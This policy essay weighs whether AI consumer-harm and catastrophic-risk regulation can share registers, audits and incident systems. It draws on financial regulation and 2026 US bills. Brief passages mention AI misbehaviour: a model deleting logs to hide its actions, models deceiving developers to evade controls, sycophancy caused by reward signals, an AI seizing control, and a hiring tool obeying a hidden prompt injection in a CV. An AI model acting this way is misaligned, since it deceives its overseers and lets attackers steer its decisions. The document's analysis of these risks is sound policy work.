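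The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 exposed a different gap. Archegos was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money. US law exempts family offices from registering as investment advisers because they have no outside clients to protect. Archegos therefore did not have to file Form PF, though its portfolio peaked at more than $160 billion and its default cost several large financial institutions more than $10 billion in total. The exemption makes sense for protecting investors but not for preventing a financial crisis. An AI register that covered only products on sale to the public would likewise miss a developer that used a dangerous model only internally.

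#### The 2024 amendments

In February 2024 the SEC and CFTC adopted a longer version of Form PF, intended both to help FSOC monitor systemic risk and to strengthen investor protection, according to SEC and CFTC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026). Advisers still don't have to use it, because the agencies have postponed the compliance date four times, from March 2025 to July 2027, as National Law Review's *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date for 2024 Form PF Amendments* (2026) explains. The latest delay, which they announced on 31 August 2026, is meant to allow more time to consider a proposal that would undo much of the expansion.

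That proposal, the SEC and CFTC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026), would raise the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion. The agencies estimate that this would exempt about 1,700 advisers, or 43% of those that now file. Yet the form would cover only 2% less of the industry's assets. A second change would raise the threshold for detailed hedge fund reports from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. It would exempt 65% of the advisers that now file those reports, but the reports would still cover 81% of hedge fund assets, compared with 92% today.

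A threshold that suits one aim can therefore be wrong for the other. Advisers with 2% of the assets are unlikely to cause a financial crisis unless many of them make the same bet as larger funds. But they can still defraud their investors, and if they stopped filing Form PF, SEC inspectors would lose confidential data they now use to prepare for inspections. The agencies answer that these advisers would still file Form ADV, which is designed for investor protection, whereas Form PF is primarily for FSOC.

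Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who supports the proposal, argues that Form PF "has wandered from its core purpose" of informing FSOC. In *“PF” Stands for Please Fix* (2026), she complains that the form produces a great deal of data at great expense without giving a useful picture of private funds. The dual purpose probably explains only part of this, because some of the questions were not very useful. The proposal would also abolish quarterly reports on certain events at private equity funds, which the SEC found less useful than expected for both purposes, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC and CFTC Propose Scaling Back Form PF Requirements* (2026).

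Experience with Form PF supports a limited version of the first premise. Both aims need a reliable list of firms, their owners and products, a responsible contact and a record of what has gone wrong. Beyond that, they need different details, often from different firms.

#### New York and the EU

New York's disclosure statement for large frontier developers contains little more than this common information. The state gave the work to its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, whereas California chose its Office of Emergency Services. In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker expects the department to examine AI developers as closely as it examines banks' and insurers' cybersecurity, making detailed requests for documents and ordering developers to change how they operate. The department's cybersecurity rules already require financial firms to report certain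 incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline that New York's AI law sets for critical safety incidents.

The department also deals with consumer harm from AI. In a 2024 circular letter, it told insurers to test whether AI systems used to accept customers and set prices discriminate unfairly. One department can therefore oversee both kinds of harm, but New York's does so under separate rules. Neither set of rules covers the CV tool, because its vendor is neither an insurer nor a frontier developer.

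The EU's AI Act puts both kinds of duty in one statute but keeps separate filings for uses and for models. It connects the two by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build products on them. A vendor can use it to learn a model's limitations before including the model in a hiring tool. Officials can't use the EU database to trace a product to the model it is built on.

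### Whether the same internal controls reduce both harms

Whistleblower protection is the clearest example of a control that can reduce both harms. An engineer who finds that a hiring tool rejects qualified women and one who finds that a frontier model can bypass its safeguards both need a way to report the problem without losing their jobs. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The risks they listed ranged from worsening inequality to human extinction. They asked for the same protections for people who raised any of them, including an end to contracts that prohibit criticism of the company.

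EU law mostly follows this approach. Its general whistleblower directive covers reports of any breach of the AI Act, whether by a small vendor or a frontier developer. The Act also uses one definition of a "serious incident", which includes deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Both unlawful discrimination by the CV tool and an attack by an AI system on a power grid could count. But providers of high-risk systems report incidents to national authorities, while developers of the largest general-purpose models report them to the AI Office.

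Documentation can also serve both aims. If a developer records every version of a system and the results of its tests, an investigator can find out which version rejected an applicant or helped an attacker. The tests will differ, but the developer must keep records equally carefully for both.

US lawmakers have often limited these controls to frontier developers and catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. An employee who reports biased hiring software must rely on other laws. The draft Great American AI Act would divide the rules in a similar way nationally. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, frontier developers would have to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo audits, and could not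 retaliate against whistleblowers. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general laws on civil rights and consumer privacy.

A company's controls can also work well for small harms but miss large ones, as BP's did at its refineries. A shared reporting channel could fail similarly. Suppose an authority receives 100,000 consumer complaints a year and ten reports of frontier models bypassing their safeguards. If staff can read only 1% of the reports, chosen at random, there is about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that they read none of the ten. Sorting reports by severity would solve much of this problem, provided that the form collects the details needed to judge severity. A report that a model "deleted a log file" could describe an ordinary fault or an attempt by the model to hide what it had done.

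These problems justify designing the channel carefully rather than abandoning it. Guha and colleagues, who doubt that many AI rules would work, still recommend adverse event reporting because officials can use it to learn about emerging risks they don't yet understand. The channel could use a single form and protect everyone who reports, while separate teams handle the two kinds of case.

### Whether small harms lead to large ones

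A small harm can be an early sign of a catastrophe if both have the same cause, and some consumer harms from AI meet this condition. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the updated model flattered users excessively and endorsed harmful ideas. The company traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal had weakened the main one that kept flattery in check. Some testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because other tests and a trial with users had gone well.

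This was a consumer harm, but it involved two problems that could matter in a catastrophe. Training can teach a model to seek approval at the expense of what its users need, and a company may override its testers' doubts when the measured results look good. This is only one case, and nobody has shown that such flattery predicts a more dangerous failure. It is still a much better warning than a CV tool that has copied past recruiters' prejudices, from which officials can learn almost nothing about whether some other model could help make a weapon.

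#### Accumulative risk

Small harms could also contribute to a catastrophe by adding up. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes this argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), which concerns human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. In a "decisive" catastrophe, an extremely capable AI system causes the disaster abruptly, for example by seizing control. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh describes a scenario in which manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights make one another worse.

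On this view, rules that protect people from fraud or discrimination may also reduce catastrophic risk. The bond market in March 2020 is a limited parallel. The main danger was that many hedge funds held the same position and might have to sell together, rather than that any one fund would fail. Regulators can detect such a danger only by combining information from many firms. They could similarly use an AI register to find that 50 hiring tools rely on one model, so that a single flaw could make the same people unemployable across a whole industry.

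However, societies also repair damage. Let h be the new damage each year and r the share of existing damage that society repairs each year. The total damage D then changes according to

D(next year) = (1 − r) × D(this year) + h,

and levels off at h/r. If new harms add five units a year and society repairs 20% of the damage, the total never exceeds 25 units if it starts below that. If society repairs only 5% a year, the total approaches 100. The model is crude, since nobody can measure social damage in such units, but it shows why small harms need not keep accumulating. It also suggests that the most dangerous ones are those that weaken the means of repair, such as courts, elections and reliable news.

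The CV tool is therefore a weak example of accumulative risk. Unfair rejections are serious for the applicants, but courts and employers can correct many of them without lasting damage to society. Forged evidence would be more dangerous if there were so much of it that courts could not establish the facts, even if each forgery did little harm by itself.

The accumulative hypothesis is also hard to test, because a society may seem healthy until a severe shock arrives. Even if it is correct, preventing harms from accumulating would not stop a decisive catastrophe. Someone who used AI to make and release a highly contagious pathogen could kill millions of people even in a society with fair hiring and trusted courts. Regulators would still need controls aimed at that danger.

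### Whether one regime is cheaper and more popular

A shared form would save companies very little money. Suppose 1,000 small vendors and five frontier developers must register. The common questions take each company 10 hours to answer, the questions on consumer harm take 40 and the questions on catastrophic risk take 500. If everyone answers everything, the total is 1,005 × 550, or about 553,000 hours. If the small vendors skip the questions on catastrophic risk, the total falls to 52,750 hours. Splitting the form in two would then add 50 hours, because only the five frontier developers would answer the common questions twice.

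The government could save more by sharing experts. Both aims require people who understand how developers train and test models, and few such people work for the state. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now receives $15 million, and would let it pay technical experts more than normal government rates. The centre could then advise employment and consumer regulators as well as test frontier models. Sharing experts wouldn't require one agency to regulate every use of AI, and Guha and colleagues advise against creating a new AI "super-agency".

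In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas make the political argument that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers could cooperate on particular policies without settling their differences. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, a civil rights group might support incident reporting to expose discrimination, while a biosecurity expert might support it to learn about attempts to make pathogens.

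Some critics fear that cooperation would be unequal, because talk of human extinction could distract the public from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than existential risks.

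This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, at least for the public's short-term reactions to headlines. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a person can easily worry about two things at once, while legislative committees have limited time and regulators have limited staff. The experiments also did not ask people to choose between two laws or divide a budget.

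A coalition for AI regulation may last longer if it includes people concerned about everyday harm, not only people who fear catastrophe. Guha and colleagues recall that a breakthrough in synthetic biology in 2010 led to a congressional hearing and warnings that amateurs would create bioweapons. The excitement faded when the predicted disasters did not occur. A costly safety regime would then have been harder to defend, even though the lack of disasters did not prove the technology was safe. Consumer harms occur every year, so voters have a continuing reason to support the regulator that deals with them.

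A broader law can also attract more opponents. California and New York limited the main duties in their frontier laws to a few large companies, so most software vendors had little reason to object. If the same laws had covered every hiring tool, civil rights groups might have supported them, but thousands of small businesses might have opposed them. A coalition can avoid this by supporting shared technical staff and whistleblower protection, but different duties for the CV tool's vendor and the frontier developer, in one statute or two.

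## The argument that the aims conflict

Duties in the same statute can still compete for rules, staff and political support. Critics of a shared instrument can point to four conflicts. A single threshold can't suit both aims, and auditors tend to concentrate on the harm they can count. Consumers need published results, but some facts about dangerous models should stay secret. Finally, a vendor can correct a hiring tool after selling it, but it may be too late to correct a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

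### Too few instruments

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out the relevant rule in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). A government that wants to hit several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments. Let x be the setting of one instrument and let two targets, y₁ and y₂, depend on it:

y₁ = a₁x + b₁ and y₂ = a₂x + b₂.

Once the government chooses x to hit the first target, it has also fixed y₂, which will match the second target only by luck. With a second instrument, the government has two equations with two unknowns, which it can normally solve. A second instrument doesn't help if it moves both outcomes in the same proportions as the first, because it can then do nothing the first can't.

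A registration threshold based on training compute is one instrument. Suppose that training the CV tool took 10^20 operations, a millionth of the frontier threshold, and that 100,000 AI products took at least that many, including 1,000 hiring tools and ten frontier models. A threshold of 10^26 would give the regulator a short list with no hiring tools on it, while one of 10^20 would cover both kinds of product and 98,990 others. If officials checked 1,000 entries on the longer list at random each year, they would check about ten hiring tools a year and one frontier model a decade.

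Lawmakers can solve this problem by adding field of use as a second trigger, as suggested in the earlier comparison of triggers. The register then has 1,010 entries. In Tinbergen's rule, instruments are settings that a government can adjust separately, rather than statutes or agencies. The rule is therefore an objection to a single threshold but not to a single register. It also concerns targets that the government wants to hit exactly, so it is no objection to sharing whistleblower protection.

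Some aims require opposite changes to the same policy. Guha and colleagues note that a government worried about existential risk might restrict access to computing power, while one worried about competition might subsidise it. A government with both concerns could subsidise small training runs and restrict the largest. But it would still have to choose between making the largest runs rarer and making them easier for new competitors to afford.

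### Effort follows what is measured

Adding a trigger is easy, but auditors have limited time. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two equally tiring tasks, so only the total effort matters to the worker. The employer pays a bonus for each extra unit of effort, at a rate set separately for each task. The worker will do both tasks only if the two rates are equal. If nobody can measure results on the second task, the employer can't pay a bonus for it, and any bonus for the first will lead the worker to neglect the second entirely. The employer may then do better to pay a fixed salary, provided that the worker will make some effort without a bonus.

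Suppose an auditor has 100 hours to examine a developer and earns $200 per finding. Checks for consumer harm, such as false medical advice, produce a finding every two hours, while checks for catastrophic risk produce one every 1,000 hours.

| Hours on consumer checks | Hours on catastrophe checks | Expected findings | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | $10,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 25.05 | $5,010 |
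| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | $20 |

Suppose that each consumer finding prevents $20,000 of harm and each catastrophe finding prevents $50 million. A hundred hours of consumer checks would prevent $1 million of harm, while a hundred hours of catastrophe checks would prevent an expected $5 million, so the bonus rewards the less valuable work.

A bonus of $100,000 for each catastrophe finding would make the two kinds of work pay the same on average. But an auditor who spent all 100 hours on catastrophe checks would still have about a 90% chance of earning no bonus, and many auditors would prefer the steadier income from the other work. A bonus that large would also tempt auditors to exaggerate doubtful dangers.

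Few audit contracts pay per finding, but inspectors have a similar incentive when their promotion depends on how many cases they close. The safety regulator criticised after the Texas City explosion had concentrated its inspections on sites with high rates of injuries, which were easy to count.

A regulator could instead pay auditors a flat fee and reward accuracy, as in the Gujarat experiment. An auditor would then earn as much for correctly reporting that a safeguard works as for finding a fault. This removes much of the bias towards consumer checks, but some remains because findings about catastrophic risk are harder to recheck. The regulator could also require a minimum number of hours on catastrophic risk, but couldn't easily tell whether the auditor used them well.

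Holmström and Milgrom's solution is to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. The employer can then offer strong bonuses in the first job without drawing effort away from the second. This is a good argument for separate audits, though both auditors could report to the same authority.

### What to publish

A job applicant benefits if the CV tool's audit is public. If the audit shows that the tool selects women at 70% of the rate for men, a rejected applicant has grounds to complain and employers have a reason to buy a different tool. But an audit of a frontier model might describe the exact wording that gets a request past the model's safety filter, and publishing that would help attackers immediately.

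Redaction can deal with much of this conflict. The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft of June 2026, would let developers remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would have developers publish a redacted audit report. Investment advisers already report some information publicly on Form ADV and some confidentially on Form PF.

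The main weakness is that the developer decides what to redact. It could remove an embarrassing paragraph and say that publishing it would endanger the public. Officials could prevent this if they saw the full text and could order the developer to restore passages. They would still need a rule for trade secrets, since a developer might claim that even its rate of harmful medical answers was commercially sensitive.

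Some facts help both consumers and attackers. For example, a prompt that makes a chatbot encourage self-harm might also make it explain how to produce a nerve agent. Security researchers have long handled similar cases by telling the software maker about a flaw privately, then publishing the details once it has had time to release a fix, often 90 days. An AI auditor could publish the failure rate immediately and the prompt later. But this works badly for open models, because the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

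Secrecy can also make catastrophes more likely. Outside experts can't find mistakes in a safety argument they aren't allowed to read, so a regulator that withholds too much loses their help.

### Whether to recall or delay

A regulator can make two mistakes about a new product: it can let a harmful one onto the market or hold back a safe one. Let p be the chance that the product has a serious flaw that a review would find, H the harm the flaw would do before the company withdrew the product, and D the cost of waiting for the review. Waiting is worthwhile if

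p × H > D.

Suppose the CV tool has a 10% chance of such a flaw, and the vendor would need three months to notice and remove it. In that time a flawed tool would wrongly reject 500 people, costing each of them $1,000. The expected harm is $50,000. If the delay for a review would cost the vendor and its customers $300,000, it is better to sell the tool now and compensate anyone it harms.

Suppose the frontier model has a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw that leads to a $100 billion catastrophe, and a recall would come too late. The expected harm is $100 million, so a delay costing $60 million is worthwhile. If the chance is one in 2,000, the expected harm falls to $50 million and the developer should release the model without delay. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, so people who agree about everything else could still disagree about whether to delay.

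Lawmakers can set different rules for different products, much as the FDA treats a pacemaker differently from a tongue depressor. This is harder when one model has many uses. When the government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, the company's harmless customers lost access too. A mandatory review of every update could also delay repairs. OpenAI removed its excessively flattering GPT-4o update within days by rolling back to an earlier version. A review law could exempt rollbacks, but it would still delay a repair that required a new version.

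The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without approval but give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to suspend or restrict them. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, according to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and last up to 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

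These limits protect customers from a long and mistaken ban. The power also covers development and internal use, so the government could act before a release. However, officials might struggle to call a risk of one in 1,000 "imminent", even when waiting is better by the calculation above.

### Britain's single financial regulator

Financial supervision offers a test of whether one organisation can pursue both aims. In 1995 Michael Taylor, a British specialist in financial regulation, published *Twin Peaks*, which started a debate in Britain and then abroad about how countries divide work among their regulators. Taylor recalls that academics and policymakers had paid little attention to the subject before then. British regulators at the time specialised in banks, securities firms or insurers. In *Redrawing the regulatory map*, Taylor (1997) argued that changes in the market had made these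 boundaries obsolete. He proposed one commission for financial stability and another for consumer protection.

The two aims can conflict at a single bank. If a bank has sold unsuitable insurance to 100,000 customers, a consumer regulator will want it to compensate them quickly. A stability regulator may fear that the payments will leave the bank dangerously short of capital. If one organisation has both jobs, it can settle the conflict internally, and outsiders may never learn which aim it put first. The regulators investigating Britain's pension mis-selling scandal had a duty to protect both firms and consumers. *Regulation Taylor*, an article in Accountancy Age, reports that consumer groups believed the regulators put the firms first.

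The two aims also require rules that cover different sets of firms. The Bank of Canada's *Financial System Review* (2012) explains that rules on how firms treat customers should apply equally to every firm in the same business, whereas different agencies can supervise the soundness of different institutions. A rule against biased hiring tools should cover large and small vendors, while a rule on catastrophic risk can reasonably cover only a few developers.

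Britain rejected Taylor's plan and created a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Hoban later complained, in *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury*, that the FSA was responsible for everything from the soundness of the largest banks to the conduct of some 25,000 financial intermediaries.

#### What the FSA found about itself

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) nearly collapsed in October 2008, and the government eventually put £45.5 billion of capital into it. The FSA examined its own part in the failure in *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (December 2011). The report found that before the crisis the FSA's managers had treated the soundness of banks as less urgent than their fair treatment of customers. They had deliberately given low priority to liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to meet payments as they fall due. The report concluded that having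 both responsibilities had created a danger that the FSA would focus less on soundness when markets seemed calm. An FSA statement carried in Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS* said the regulator had been "too focused on conduct regulation".

This is good evidence for the conflict, since the FSA was admitting its own failure. But the government had already decided to replace the FSA, and the report gives other causes that a separate stability regulator would also have faced. International capital rules were far too weak. Under the rules adopted after the crisis, RBS would have had a capital ratio of about 2% at the end of 2007, compared with the 9.5% later expected of such a bank in normal times. Regulators around the world wrongly believed that financial markets corrected themselves, and British politicians repeatedly asked for lighter regulation.

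Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that suffered a run by its depositors in September 2007, provides weaker support for separating the aims, because a regulator with only one aim can also supervise badly. In 2008 the FSA's internal auditors reported that the bank's supervisors had set no programme for reducing its risks and had allowed 36 months between full assessments, the longest gap permitted. According to the RBS report, FSA staff carried out the regulator's approach badly at Northern Rock, whereas at RBS the approach itself was wrong.

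#### The split and the counter-evidence

In April 2013 Britain divided the FSA's work between the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). British banks have become safer since then, but international capital rules also became much stricter, so the split does not explain all of the improvement. Having a dedicated conduct regulator has not always protected consumers either. The investment firm London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 bondholders, and an official inquiry found that the FCA had not supervised it effectively.

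Other countries' records are mixed. Australia, the best-known example of twin peaks, came through the 2008 crisis well. The Netherlands also had separate regulators, but it had to nationalise the Dutch businesses of the bank Fortis and put €10 billion into another bank, ING. The Dutch finance minister had taken advice from the central bank, which was the stability regulator, before approving the 2007 takeover of ABN AMRO, which badly weakened both RBS and Fortis. Singapore had a single regulator, and none of its main banks needed a rescue. But thousands of its consumers had bought complex notes that lost most or all of their value when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

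These comparisons cover too few countries, with banks that differ too much, to show which structure is better. They do show that a single regulator doesn't necessarily neglect stability and that separate regulators can still miss a crisis. Taylor (2009), in *The Road From “Twin Peaks”*, still argued after the crisis that some form of twin peaks would suit the United States better than a single regulator.

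Splitting responsibility for one aim among several bodies is risky too. Hoban also blamed the crisis on an arrangement that divided responsibility for systemic risk among three institutions, so none of them took charge. This is an argument for making one named office responsible for catastrophic risk from AI, whether or not the same authority protects consumers.

### The federal bargain of June 2026

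The two aims can conflict in a legislature even when they would not conflict in a regulator's daily work. The June draft of the Great American AI Act combined independent audits of large frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal analysis, explains this combination as a bargain between the bill's two sponsors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had long wanted federal law to override state AI laws, accepted substantial safety requirements, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had supported more oversight of AI, accepted limits on the states.

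Consumer groups and unions objected that this bargain required sacrifices from them and gave them little in return. The Consumer Federation of America argued in *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026) that the draft would often stop states from protecting residents against harms they were already experiencing. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the draft did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud or harm to young people (Tech Times, 2026). In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered "Hard no". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

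Many of these critics did not object to the audits. A joint letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), called transparency for the largest developers worthwhile and said Congress could require it without restricting the states. Some opposition to the audits came from industry. The trade group NetChoice, quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), feared that the audits would expose trade secrets.

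#### Whether laws on use were safe

The sponsors replied that the freeze spared the laws that protect consumers, since states could still regulate the deployment and use of AI and enforce their general laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said product liability claims would also survive. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the draft, said states could still protect children, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

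The dispute is about whether lawmakers can separate development from use. Demand Progress argues in a letter that they can't, because developers make a model safe mainly through training. If a state bans chatbots that help users build biological weapons, or algorithms that refuse loans because of race, a company may have to change how it trains its model. It could then argue in court that the state was regulating development. Demand Progress adds that even a weak argument could deter a state attorney general who can't afford years of litigation.

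Bullock expects courts to consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively imposed a rule on slaughterhouses that federal law barred states from imposing. By the same reasoning, courts would probably strike down a state law if companies could realistically obey it only by changing how they develop a model, even if it were written as a restriction on use.

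A law requiring employers to tell applicants about the CV tool would survive, as would a discrimination claim under general civil rights law. A law requiring the vendor to correct bias in the model before selling it probably would not survive. A ban on using tools with an impact ratio below 0.8 would be harder to classify, because employers could comply by choosing a different tool, but the vendor might have to retrain its model to keep them as customers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) similarly notes that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment.

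The sponsors' reply is therefore convincing for notices, appeals and discrimination claims but weak for harms that developers can prevent only before release. Bullock lists chatbot laws that protect children among the doubtful cases and adds that the draft offered child safety campaigners no new protection in exchange.

#### How the bargain changed

Bullock proposed that federal rules on catastrophic risk should replace only state rules on the same subject. The sponsors moved in that direction in July, when they split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules for frontier models in the FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve rules on the use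 of AI and laws protecting minors.

On 19 November Trahan went further and published a summary under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This would remove most of the consumer groups' objection but give industry much less of the uniformity it wanted. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so she may need fewer Republican votes in the new Congress.

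The conflict over the June draft therefore came largely from what would be given up in exchange for the audits. Frontier audits do not prevent a state from regulating hiring tools, but Congress can trade away state regulation to get them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker in Utah, has suggested a division of responsibility that would avoid such a trade. He would leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and make the federal government responsible for catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

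### A shared register with separate audits

One compromise is to share the register and the incident system but keep the audits separate. Every covered company would report its owners, a contact, its products, their uses and the models it built them on. The hiring tool's auditor would measure its selection and error rates, while a different auditor would examine the frontier developer's safeguards and security. Each audit would have its own standard and budget.

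The FRONTIER Act contains part of this design. It would create a public register of large frontier developers and a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and it keeps its compliance and adequacy audits separate. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft had left out the ownership and business filings that New York and Illinois require. But the bill's register would still omit the CV tool, so lawmakers would have to add hiring as a second trigger for registration.

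A shared incident system would be most useful when the same weakness can cause both kinds of harm. Suppose an employer discovers that an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction, in white-on-white text, telling its AI screening tool to give the CV the highest score, and that the tool did so. This is unfair to the other applicants, and the same weakness could let an attacker take control of an AI agent that manages a power company's computers. Officials could send the employer's report to the teams responsible for each kind of harm and use the register to find other products built on the same model.

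The table tests the design against the four conflicts.

| Conflict | What the design changes | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Too few instruments | Two triggers feed one register | Dangerous products that meet neither trigger |
| Effort follows measurement | Each audit has its own staff and budget | Officials who sort incident reports may still favour common harms |
| Publicity | Each entry has a public part and a confidential part | Someone must decide where each fact belongs |
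| Tolerance for error | Recall for hiring tools, and earlier checks for frontier models | A delay to one model affects all the products built on it |

To reduce the problem with incident reports, the authority could reserve some staff for rare dangers and not judge them by how many cases they close. It would also need reports of events that injure nobody. Under the FRONTIER Act, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a planned test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. No customer would complain about such an event, so the authority would depend on the developer or a whistleblower to report it.

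Aviation shows that a shared system can take reports in confidence and still inform the public. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and other aviation staff, removed identifying details, and published many of them in a database. The aviation regulator pays for the system but does not run it, which makes people more willing to admit mistakes. Removing such details would work less well for frontier AI, because readers could often guess which of the few developers had filed a report.

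Separate audits cost more when one company needs both. If a frontier developer also sold a hiring tool, two audit teams would each need to learn how the developer trains and tests its models. The teams could share basic records, but the developer would still face two sets of questions. Most companies, like the CV tool's small vendor, would need only the consumer audit and would pay nothing extra.

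The two auditors might also give a developer incompatible advice. The security auditor could recommend keeping every user's conversations for two years, to detect someone planning an attack over several months. The consumer auditor could recommend deleting them after 30 days, because many contain medical or family secrets. Guha and colleagues warn against assuming that private organisations can easily turn broad principles into neutral technical rules. Lawmakers would have to decide how long developers may keep the conversations and who may read them.
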